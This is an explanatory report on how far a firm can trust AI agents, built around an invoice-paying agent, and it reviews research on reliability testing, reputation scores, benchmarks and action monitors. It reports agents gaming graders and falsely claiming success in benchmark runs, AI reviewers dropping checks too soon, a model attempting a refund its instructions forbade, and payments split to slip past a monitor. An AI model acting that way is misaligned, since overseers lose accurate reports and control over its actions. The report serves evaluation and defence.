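The most sceptical estimate is 46 times the most optimistic one after one day and 1.4 times after six months, although both use the same evidence. An early score therefore mostly reflects its designer's assumptions, such as the mid-scale starting score in Microsoft's toolkit.

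Starting with an optimistic assumption does little to shorten the wait before the firm can support a demanding claim. The 999 imaginary correct payments replace about 1,000 of the 29,956 real ones it would otherwise need, which shortens a six-year wait by two and a half months.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

The same difficulty is well known in safety-critical software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a program that has run for some time without failing. If failures occur at a constant rate and the observer has no prior opinion about that rate, the program has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after six months of correct payments, the firm has a 50% chance of another six months without an error.

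Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior opinion would need to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, before giving it even odds of running another billion. A strong prior opinion can replace some of this testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. In one published example, an observer sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the system has even odds of lasting a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given the system a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began.

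Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault. A firm that rewrites its agent's prompt after every bad payment runs the same risk, and has to collect new evidence about the revised agent.

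An agent with a €500 cap does not need to be as reliable as aviation systems. But if the firm raised the cap to €50,000 and wanted to keep the same maximum expected loss, the failure rate would have to be a hundred times lower. The firm would then need about three million correct payments to show that the rate was below 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, which would take more than 600 years at the current pace.

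### Faster tests

The firm could run tens of thousands of simulated invoices in far less than six years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible, and say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. With more tests, however, the main doubts become whether the test set-up is realistic and whether it correctly identifies failures.

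Planted forgeries solve part of this problem because the firm knows the right answer in advance. If the agent rejects 299 out of 299 independent forgeries, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 such forgeries. If at most 1 in 100 real invoices is forged, fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 will go to a forger. These 299 well-chosen tests support as strong a claim about fraud as six years of ordinary payments. The claim fails if real forgeries are better than the planted ones or more common than the firm thinks, and it does not cover other mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice.

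Testing a task in stages can reduce the number of test runs needed even further. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which success was the outcome of concern. Two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of the task's four milestones. Under the paper's assumptions, the 40 failed runs per model give 97.5% confidence that 166 independent attempts at the whole task would have less than a 1% chance of producing at least one success. Reaching the same conclusion by testing the whole task directly would take about 61,000 attempts, all of them failures.

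A fraudulent payment also happens in stages. The agent believes a forged email, changes the supplier's bank details and pays the invoice. The firm could test each stage separately, but the agent may reach a stage in a different state from the one the testers prepared. The stages may also fail together, because the same model handles them all and an email that deceives it at one stage may deceive it at the next. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same purpose. The programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder for every team to handle.

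### Five ways to start

A low default score protects relying parties from cheats who return under a new identity, but it may shut out every newcomer. *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces* (Kerr, 2007) treats trust as a currency. In one example, a seller sets aside one unit of trust for every $5 of a sale, gets it back with 20% more if the sale is honest, and loses it otherwise. A newcomer with no units cannot sell anything, but if newcomers get free units, a cheat can spend them and return under a new identity to get more.

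In Kerr's example, a seller who starts with one unit can make a $500 sale after 26 honest ones. This gives a seller with more goods to sell a reason not to cheat, but 26 sales without a failure are weak evidence of competence. They rule out only failure rates above 11%, with 95% confidence.

Some ranking systems try to help newcomers directly. *Internet 3.0* (2025) guarantees every new agent a score above zero, so that it never disappears from the rankings. However, if each name receives an equal starting share, an operator with 1,000 names receives 1,000 shares. *Anduin* (2026), a system based on payment histories, instead leaves new providers unrated until at least one buyer with overlapping suppliers has used them. New buyers in such markets may start with a curated list of providers, in which case the curator decides which newcomers to include.

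**Vouching** gives a newcomer a starting reputation based on the reputations of its endorsers. In a simulation, *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) added three new members to a trust network built from the review site Epinions. The newcomer with mostly high-reputation endorsers started with a high score, and the one with mostly low-reputation endorsers started with a low score. This shows that the formula works as designed, but not that well-connected newcomers behave better. Vouching shuts out honest operators without contacts, and it fails when endorsers collude or know the operator but not the agent.

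A **deposit** can work even if nobody knows who the newcomer is, because the money remains if the operator disappears. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a related method, in which new agents gain their first trusted connections through limited grants and initial payments. It calls this expense a market entry cost, which an operator must pay again to start more false identities. Deposits and fees shut out operators with little capital. A deposit also does not deter an agent that can steal more than it would forfeit, and someone must have the authority to decide when to take the money.

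A **supervised trial** requires no contacts or capital, but it needs a reviewer, which a very small business may not have. A short trial also proves little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that ten approved actions without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. The invoice agent makes ten payments in half a day. The reviewer may also start approving actions out of habit, or may catch errors that would go through without supervision. Planting forgeries in the trial tests both the agent and the reviewer.

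**Inherited operator reputation** lets an established company's new agent start with more authority than an unknown company's. It shuts out new companies, however good their agents are. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose previous *n* products all succeeded. With no other information, the probability that the next one will also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of failure. They regard even this estimate as optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a reliable way to measure similarity for software.

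For its own agent, the firm's best option is a supervised trial with planted forgeries, while the €500 cap limits the loss from each mistake. For a stranger's agent, the firm should first find out who the operator is. If it can't identify the operator, it should rely more on a deposit than on a score or an endorsement, since the operator may have faked both.

### How quickly AI agents stop checking each other

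The party relying on an agent may itself be an AI agent. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how such agents respond to a partner's record, using a survival game with four players. Each player knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes if somebody submits all four answers correctly. A player can spend one of its four coins to check another player's puzzle. A player who submits a wrong answer dies, but if nobody submits in a round, the game eliminates a player at random.

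Three of the players ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script that determined when it would be wrong, and the others could infer its mistakes only from conflicting answers or a failed escape. Chen compared the number of checks per game with the number the same model made without memory of earlier games, and counted a drop below this baseline as trust.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a partner who was always right | With a partner who was wrong once, in the first game |
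|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four more capable models checked about 60–85% less. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked. GPT-5.4-mini checked about 40% less, but Chen is inconsistent about whether that drop was statistically significant.

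The last column covers only games in which the partner was right, so it shows the lasting effect of the early failure. GPT-5.1 made nearly three times as many checks as it did with a perfect partner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to its baseline. Sonnet's total did not change, which does not fit Chen's general statement that checking settled well above the level for a perfect partner. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also aimed far more of their checks at the partner that had failed, while Opus and Sonnet kept spreading theirs across the team.

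When the partner failed twice after three reliable games, Opus made 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87. Sonnet also responded to the timing of failures, aiming 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner after two consecutive failures, compared with 24% after two failures spread further apart. A reviewing agent might therefore treat the firm's payment agent more harshly for two errors in one week than for one in March and one in June.

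Constant checking did not keep players safe in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every scenario, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted an answer. That result depends on the game's penalty for delay, whereas a supplier can usually wait a day for its money. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the perfect partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

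More worryingly, the capable models began checking less after seeing little evidence of reliability. One Opus player justified skipping checks by citing the team's reliable play in games 3 to 10. Eight games without a failure are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 31%. If the firm used a second agent to review payments, the reviewer might start skipping checks long before the record justified it. The firm could instead use ordinary code to set the share of payments reviewed, and give the reviewer no access to the payment agent's record. A dishonest payment agent could then not reduce the number of checks by behaving well for a week before it cheats.

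## Judging whether a score has been gamed

A score is useful to a relying party only if a high one is hard to get without doing good work. The firm's own log is fairly safe from gaming because outsiders cannot add entries to it. But if the firm wants to replace its invoice agent with one that a stranger offers online, it must rely on scores that other people produced, either ratings from earlier clients or results on published tests.

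### Four ways to distort a rating

An online registry might show an average client rating for each invoice agent. An operator can raise that average through false praise, meaning good ratings for service that was poor or never took place. A competitor can lower it through false blame, meaning bad ratings that the agent did not earn. An operator can also get rid of true ratings by abandoning the identity that earned them, which is called whitewashing. If an operator builds a record on trivial tasks, every rating may be true but give little evidence of how well the agent would do the work the next client needs.

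An agent that pays 1,000 invoices of €1 correctly and then sends €500 to a fraudster has a success rate of 99.9% by number of payments but only 67% by value. Weighting ratings by value exposes this kind of record, but it also lets an operator who is secretly its own client inflate its score by generating large payments at little cost.

An investigator can examine the entries that false ratings leave, but whitewashing leaves no entries. A record of trivial tasks looks like a good record unless it shows what each task was. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru note in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that reputation systems also try to preserve anonymity, which makes it harder to find out who is behind a rating.

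### What an average rating would have to satisfy

ERC-8004, the blockchain protocol with public registries of agents and client feedback, lets almost anyone rate an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the protocol's launch (29 January 2026 on Ethereum and 3 February on the other two) to 13 May 2026. The dataset contains 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. The protocol's registry for validators' checks was not yet running on any of the three chains.

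Most of the registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service.

A rating in this system is a number with up to two free-text tags that describe what it measures. The registry stores the ratings and can return their average. The study sets four conditions that the average must meet before a relying party can trust it, and finds that the average meets none.

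Averaging ratings makes sense only if all the numbers measure the same thing on the same scale. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a third-party guide for developers, gives nine examples of what a number can mean, including a quality rating of 87 out of 100, a response time of 560 milliseconds and total revenue of $560. The average of these three is 402, and a slower response would raise it. Selecting ratings with the same tag solves only part of the problem. Of the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", half were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

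The average must also be robust, so that a few dishonest ratings cannot move it very far. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one further rating of *x* brings the average to a target τ when

*x* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One extra rating of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9) would bring that average to zero. The registry accepts this rating because its only limit is 10³⁸ in either direction. An agent with more honest ratings would need a larger negative rating to cancel them, but no agent will ever collect enough ratings to reach that limit.

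Each rating should also reflect a real transaction. The registry stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but the operator can do so from a different wallet (a blockchain account). On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. In the study, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of transfer that x402, a payment protocol for software, uses there. The others may still have dealt with an agent, by using a free service or paying in another way.

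The last condition is that distorting a score costs more than it brings in. The median fee for a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Among Base agents with traceable income, the median income was $0.70, or 259 times the fee. Ratings are cheap by comparison, but an agent's past income does not measure what an attacker would gain. Whether cheating pays depends on what the operator could steal and what it could lose. The study also does not establish that anyone lost money because of a manipulated score.

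### How many reviewers were really one party

To find Sybil reviewers, the study traced the source of the first money each reviewer's wallet received, since a wallet needs money to pay fees. If several wallets led back to the same source, directly or through other wallets, the study treated them as one group. It also linked groups across the three chains when they shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
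|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents that received flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

These percentages measure shared funding, which is not proof of fraud. Unrelated people can share a funding source, for example when a cryptocurrency exchange pays thousands of customers from one account. The study excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funding sources, but does not mention excluding exchanges. It also reports no error rate, and nobody has independently confirmed which reviewers belong together.

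The behaviour of the largest groups makes an innocent explanation less likely. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Nearly three-quarters of these ratings were exactly 70, and 6,295 of them appeared within 24 hours. On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of those wallets made any further transactions. The operator sent the money through a smart contract, which the main test does not cover, so the test probably misses some coordinated reviewers as well as flagging some honest ones.

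The BSC result depends heavily on one group of 20 wallets. If they belonged to honest reviewers, the flagged share of BSC ratings would fall from 96% to about 22%. Their behaviour makes this hard to believe, but the 96% figure is still imprecise because BSC has only 76 reviewers.

Removing the flagged ratings leaves most rated agents on BSC and Base with no score. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, only 3,770 keep at least one rating. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median score on Ethereum by 11 points and lowered it on BSC by 9. The median on Base hardly changed.

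The study found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, and their scores on the two chains were uncorrelated (0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). This result does not depend on identifying Sybils. If both scores measured an agent's quality, agents that score higher on one chain should tend to score higher on the other. Reviewers on the two chains use different tags, which may explain part of the mismatch, but a client still cannot tell which score to use.

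Some evidence supports the registry. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that agents with more blockchain activity tended to have higher adjusted reputations. It covered Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote a much smaller share of the ratings than on the other two chains. But active agents are not necessarily reliable, and the analysis concluded that the system does not yet work as a mature trust network.

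### What better averaging can repair

The simplest fix is to limit every rating to a scale of 0 to 100, so that one absurd number can no longer ruin an average. Another is to use the median (the middle rating) instead of the mean, so that dishonest reviewers can't control the score until there are roughly as many of them as honest ones. The table shows what it would take to bring the most-rated agent's score below 90 under each rule, using the fees from the study.

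| Scoring rule | False ratings needed | Fees on Base | Fees on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no limits | 1 | $0.003 | $0.06 |
| Mean, ratings from 0 to 100 | 171 | $0.46 | $9.41 |
| Median, ratings from 0 to 100 | about 1,550 | $4.20 | $85 |

Using the median makes this attack more than a thousand times as expensive, but it still costs only $4.20 on Base. This agent is also unusually well protected, because the average rated agent has only two to seven ratings, depending on the chain. Even on a limited scale, a single extra rating of 100 lifts the median agent's score to 90. If an agent has two honest ratings, three dishonest ones control its median.

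The registry could also count only one rating per reviewer. This would prevent cases like one on Base, where one reviewer rated the same agent up to 1,181 times, but someone could still spread the same ratings over many wallets. The study therefore suggests capping the influence of each funding source, which would catch careless operators but not those whose wallets have no visible connection.

Requiring proof of payment would help only if the registry checked the proof. Reviewers can currently enter anything. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment and the same share of the ratings with no evidence. A checked payment would show that money changed hands, but an operator could still pay itself.

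The study also recommends a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. This raises the cost of lying, but somebody has to judge the disputes, as with a newcomer's deposit. None of these repairs addresses whitewashing, which removes the ratings a better formula would need, or a record built on trivial tasks, where the ratings are true.

### The designers' answer

The protocol's designers never meant the raw average to serve as a trust score. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the first draft of the standard, deliberately leaves reputation formulas to services outside the blockchain. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site acknowledges that Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. It describes the protocol's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and expects other companies to work out which reviewers deserve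 attention.

This is a reasonable division of labour. A firm looking for an invoice agent and a trader looking for an investment agent want different things from a score, and a public record lets each apply its own formula. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* does not dispute this, but argues that the reviewer-rating services the design depends on do not yet exist. It also points out that services outside the blockchain must work from the same unreliable ratings.

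QuickNode's website for browsing the registry already filters entries, averaging only numbers from 0 to 100 whose tags look like quality scores (QuickNode, 2026). This excludes response times and revenue, but a false rating of 100 still counts.

The later draft was stricter than the version now in use. It limited scores to the range from 0 to 100 and let clients rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them. These rules would have prevented the −155,000 rating and made it harder for strangers to post false blame. However, they would have let operators choose their reviewers, which would not have prevented false praise and could have silenced dissatisfied clients.

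### Why a score cannot treat everyone alike

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005), which Hu and colleagues cite, proves that if a reputation function treats all identities alike and does not give everyone the same score, somebody can gain by creating false identities. A relying party therefore cannot use a cleverer formula to avoid choosing whose ratings count.

Traupman, a computer scientist, explains that "treating identities alike" means scores stay the same if the participants swap labels. The scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the raters are. The mean and the median both have this property.

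The proof works by duplicating the network. Suppose 100 participants have rated each other and Anna has the highest score. An attacker invents 100 more identities and has them rate each other in the same pattern. The network now consists of two identical halves, so a formula that uses only the pattern of ratings must give the real Anna and the attacker's copy of her the same score.

The theorem shows that an attack is possible but not that it is cheap. The theorem matters because, as Douceur found, a party on an open network can usually pose as many parties unless some authority certifies identities. If each identity and rating costs enough, copying a whole network becomes too expensive. It is not too expensive on Base, where duplicating all 122,798 ratings would cost about $330 in fees, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

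The result need not hold for functions that start from a chosen trusted party. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues report in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that Cheng and Friedman proved some of these asymmetric functions resistant to Sybils. A well-known example treats trust as a flow through pipes of limited size, and an agent's score is the most trust that can reach it from the relying party.

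Suppose the firm starts by assigning 10 units of trust to its bank, and the bank has assigned 3 units to an agent. The agent's operator can create 1,000 identities that praise the agent and each other, but this does not raise the agent's score, because any trust that reaches the agent or these identities must come from the bank's 3 units.

This workaround has several drawbacks. An agent no longer has one score that everybody can look up, because firms with different starting points will get different scores. An agent that nobody in the trusted network has used gets a score of zero, however good it is, which makes the cold-start problem worse. If the bank makes a mistake or takes a bribe, the error reaches every firm that uses the bank as its starting point. The bank also gains power over which agents can enter the market, even though it may know far more about its customers' finances than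 about how well their software reads invoices.

The protection is also incomplete, because each of the 1,000 false identities can score up to 3 if the firm calculates their scores separately. The operator hasn't gained a higher score, but it may have gained 1,000 identities the firm would trust with a small job. Stannat and colleagues study networks in which participants do work for one another, and set stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for resisting such attacks.

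The firm can accept these drawbacks because it needs only one invoice agent and can start from its accountant and a few businesses it knows. Three ratings from them are more useful than 1,552 from unknown wallets, although the firm can't learn anything about rare errors from only three clients.

### Test results that do not mean what they seem to

A benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them) avoids some of these problems, because strangers cannot vote on the result. But an agent may find a way to get a passing grade without doing the task. Whoever reports the score must then decide how to count that run.

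In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had to decide how to count cheating when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimate was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust.

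The lowest estimate corresponds to about a day and a half of human work and the highest to nearly seven weeks. No way of counting cheating runs is clearly correct. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly, which may be untrue. Excluding them removes more evidence from the tasks where cheating is more common. A relying party who sees only one of the three estimates cannot tell how much it depends on the way cheating runs were counted.

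Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked behind individual scores. They ran five agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that small programs grade automatically. They then applied four checks to the recorded results:

- Does the benchmark's own grading program give the same result when someone runs it again on the saved output?
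- Can each value in the answer be traced to a calculation the agent ran or a legitimate source it read?
- Does the agent's final report match the regraded result?
- Does the agent get the same grade (pass, partial or fail) when it attempts the task five times?

A language model helped label the evidence for some checks, with three votes on each label, and fixed rules then decided the outcome. The first three checks covered 97 tasks because 11 others could not be regraded. For the last check, the researchers repeated 50 tasks with all five agents.

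| Agent's model | Runs with an unearned answer (of 97) | Confirmed false claims of success (of 97) | Tasks with a changing grade (of 50) | Recorded passes that cleared all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 17 | 11 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 55 | 23 | 4 of 15 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 35 | 12 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 40 | 9 | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 27 | 14 | 1 of 13 |

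Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes on the repeated tasks cleared all four checks (22.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.0% to 32.6%). The agents failed for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol had the most consistent grades but the most unearned answers. Sonnet had few unearned answers, but it made the most false claims and had the least consistent grades. About half of Sonnet's false claims were overstatements, such as reporting that every check had passed when its own numbers were too low.

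The other 77% of passes did not necessarily involve cheating. An agent that passes a task three times out of five may have done honest work each time. The rules also reject a pass if the grading program cannot run again or if no values in the answer can be traced. An "unearned" answer is one with no visible calculation behind it, which does not show that the agent intended to deceive anyone. Nor does a false claim of success show that the agent knew it had failed.

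The researchers checked by hand all 63 unearned answers attributed to Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol and agreed with every label, so the labels seem fairly accurate where checked. The labelling model belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol received the most unfavourable verdicts, so there is no obvious favouritism. Even without the two checks that rely most on these labels, only 34 of the 84 passes remain.

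However, the check for unearned answers can miss many of them. The researchers inserted correct values into runs that had passed the check. It caught 36 of 38 values that had no source, but only 2 of 45 that a program had written out. A made-up value that passes through a program looks much like a calculated one, so the true number of unearned answers could be higher than the check found.

The consistency test gave different results when it was repeated. In one set of repeats, Sonnet's grade changed on 25% of 87 tasks. In a second set, which used 50 of the same tasks, it changed on 46%. Five runs are evidently too few to determine how stable an agent is on a given task.

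Sediqin and colleagues applied the same checks to public results from five agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Of 180 recorded passes, 76 (42.2%) cleared all four checks. The main problem was inconsistency, as 68 passes came from tasks whose grade changed between runs. Only 4.5–12.1% of tasks had unearned answers, depending on the model. These figures may be too low, because many tasks ask for code and the check does not detect code that an agent wrote only to satisfy the tests.

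Recorded passes also tended to be lucky runs. When a grade changed on a task that the agent had originally passed, the average score over the repeats was lower than the recorded one for every model on both benchmarks. This can happen without cheating, because selecting good results also selects some that were good by chance, and those will look worse when repeated.

The firm can use the same four checks on an invoice agent. It can recalculate the test score from the payment files, check whether the agent looked up the order before approving an invoice, compare the agent's summary with the bank statement, and repeat the test. Repeating the test is particularly useful for forgeries, because an agent that rejects a certain forgery 80% of the time will probably pass a single test but has only a 33% chance of rejecting it five times in a row.

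### Where Goodhart's law applies

The usual explanation for unreliable scores is Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Client ratings, for example, may track quality closely as long as nobody tries to influence them. Once high ratings bring in business, operators look for ways to raise them, and some of those ways do not improve the work.

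The law fits false praise, records built on trivial tasks, and agents that learn to satisfy a grading program instead of doing the task. In the ERC-8004 data, it fits Ethereum best, where flagged ratings went mainly to agents that a client might hire. Among rated agents there with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had received flagged ratings. Where these agents also had other ratings for comparison, the flagged ones had raised the median score by about 16 points. Among agents with no address for a registration file, only 9% had received flagged ratings.

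On Base, 98.5% of rated agents without such an address had received flagged ratings. Clients cannot look up these agents, so it is hard to see who gains from rating them. The reviewers may have had a purpose other than raising a particular agent's score.

Other problems would remain even if nobody tried to game the score. The registry would still average response times with quality ratings, grading programs would still make mistakes, and agents would still pass a task one day and fail it the next. Clearer definitions and repeated tests can reduce these errors, but they do not prevent gaming. Preventing it requires tests the agent has not seen, ratings that take money or effort to fake, or reviewers the relying party has chosen. Keeping the scoring rules secret might also help, although researchers disagree about whether to publish them.

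A relying party can game its own test without any dishonesty. Suppose a firm plants 299 forged invoices and the agent misses four. The firm keeps rewriting the agent's prompt and rerunning the same test until the agent catches all 299. A perfect score would normally let the firm claim with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 1 in 100 forgeries, but this one doesn't, because the firm chose the prompt for its success on those particular invoices. The firm needs 299 new forgeries for the final test, and if the agent misses any of them, it needs another new set to test the next prompt.

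## Writing and enforcing rules on an agent's actions

A firm that doubts an agent's score can still limit what the agent does. Suppose the owner decides on the rule "no payment above €500 without approval". Somebody must first turn that sentence into a policy.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such policies. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what happens if they do). In their example, an agent must ask its user before it transfers money to anyone who is not a verified family member. The firm's rule would look similar:

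```
rule @large_payment
trigger Payment
check
    amount_above_500
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the agent prepares a payment, the monitor checks the amount. If it is above €500, the monitor pauses the agent and prompts the clerk for a decision. A rule can also stop the action, run a different one, or make the language model re-examine its plan. The last option returns the decision to the model, which the rule was supposed to restrain.

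In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by programming agents. It worked less well when a language model wrote the rules. For agents that control robots, about 96% of the actions flagged by rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote were hazardous, but those rules missed 29% of the hazards.

### Paying €900 as two payments of €450

An agent pays a supplier's €900 invoice as two payments of €450. The monitor checks each payment separately and allows both, although it would have refused a single payment of €900. Such a split can happen without any intent to evade the rule. The agent may be looking for another way to finish the task after a refusal, or the supplier may have sent two invoices for one job.

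Actions that are each allowed can together exceed a limit, which *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls a "cumulative sum violation". In its example, an agent makes three $90 purchases, each within a $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily cap of $250. A program that checks each purchase separately cannot detect this. To do so, it must keep a running total and add each purchase to the right one.

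The firm could therefore require approval for any payment that takes a running total above €500. It would then have to decide what the total covers. In the table, the 400 monthly invoices are assumed to come at random from 40 suppliers, with amounts spread evenly up to €500.

| Total that may not exceed €500 without approval | Legitimate payments it holds up | How a split can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
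| Per supplier per day | Payments to about two suppliers a day | Pay the second half tomorrow |
| Per supplier per week | Payments to about 22 of the 40 suppliers each week | Pay the second half next week, or bill from two companies |
| Per purchase order | A standing order for €200 a month, from the third month | Split the order too |

The daily total takes little of the clerk's time but is easy to evade. The weekly total is harder to evade, but it holds up so many ordinary payments that the clerk may start approving them without thinking. The total per order is probably the best of the three, if the firm exempts standing orders and someone other than the agent creates the orders.

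The total must also include payments still in progress. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, computes daily spending from completed payments. With such a total, the agent could submit the second €450 payment before the first had gone through, unless the system handles payments one at a time. In the paper's experiments, the spending policy reduced total spending by 27.3%, or $150, and 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper attributes the low success rate to intentional blocking of requests that exceeded the budget. A firm could not tell from these figures how many of the blocked purchases it needed.

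The new rule may have no effect, depending on how the system combines rules. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, a payment goes ahead if any one of the agent's policies permits it. This makes it easy to grant separate permissions for separate suppliers. But if the firm adds the running total as a second policy while keeping the original €500 rule, the original rule still approves both halves of the €900. The firm would have to put both limits in the same policy or use a system in which one rule's refusal overrides another's permission.

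No choice of total removes the problem entirely. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy language that can refer to an agent's earlier actions and the data it has read, acknowledges that there is generally no policy that allows only appropriate behaviour. Whether behaviour is appropriate can depend on what a text means, for example when an email is supposed to summarise a document faithfully. Similarly, two invoices for "maintenance, €450" may be for one job or two, and the amounts alone do not show which.

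### Permissions that change during a task

A firm can instead block all tool calls except those a rule allows. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the first list of permitted calls from the user's task and then propose changes as the agent learns more.

A separate program called an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares each proposed list with the old one. If the new list permits nothing extra, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone must approve the change, unless the operator has set the system to accept or refuse all such changes.

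Suppose the agent's task is to process an invoice for €480. It starts with permission to read the invoice and the supplier file. Once it has found the supplier's account number, the model proposes permission to pay €480 to that account, which needs approval. If a forged email then causes the model to propose permission to edit bank details, that needs approval too. The solver ensures that the agent gains neither permission without approval, but it cannot tell which request is malicious, so the approver still has to recognise the fraud.

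Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could plausibly read each request carefully.

Operators can also write Progent's rules by hand. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that this remains error-prone even with Progent's validation tools, which check for type errors and overlapping conditions. The €500 rule would pass both checks, because its only fault is that it applies to each payment separately.

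### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules require one action to come before another. The firm might want the agent to look up the order before it pays an invoice, or to get approval before a payment takes an order's total above €500. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system built to enforce such rules.

Its language has terms such as "Before" and "After", and its rules can refer to stored data and the results of earlier calls. For example, one rule lets a shop's customer-service agent open an order only if the agent has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer.

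Agent-C keeps a record of every tool call and its result. When the language model proposes a new call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It adds the call provisionally to the record.
2. It translates the record and the rules into logical formulas.
3. It uses an SMT solver to find out whether the record could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules.
4. If so, it lets the call go ahead. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

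In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and transferred the customer to a human.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, a guard in which a second language model judges each action against the written policy. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated shop (115 tasks) or airline (50 tasks) and another language model plays the customer. They added 34 tasks in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. Three sizes of Qwen3, a model whose weights anyone can download, attempted the tasks three times with each guard.

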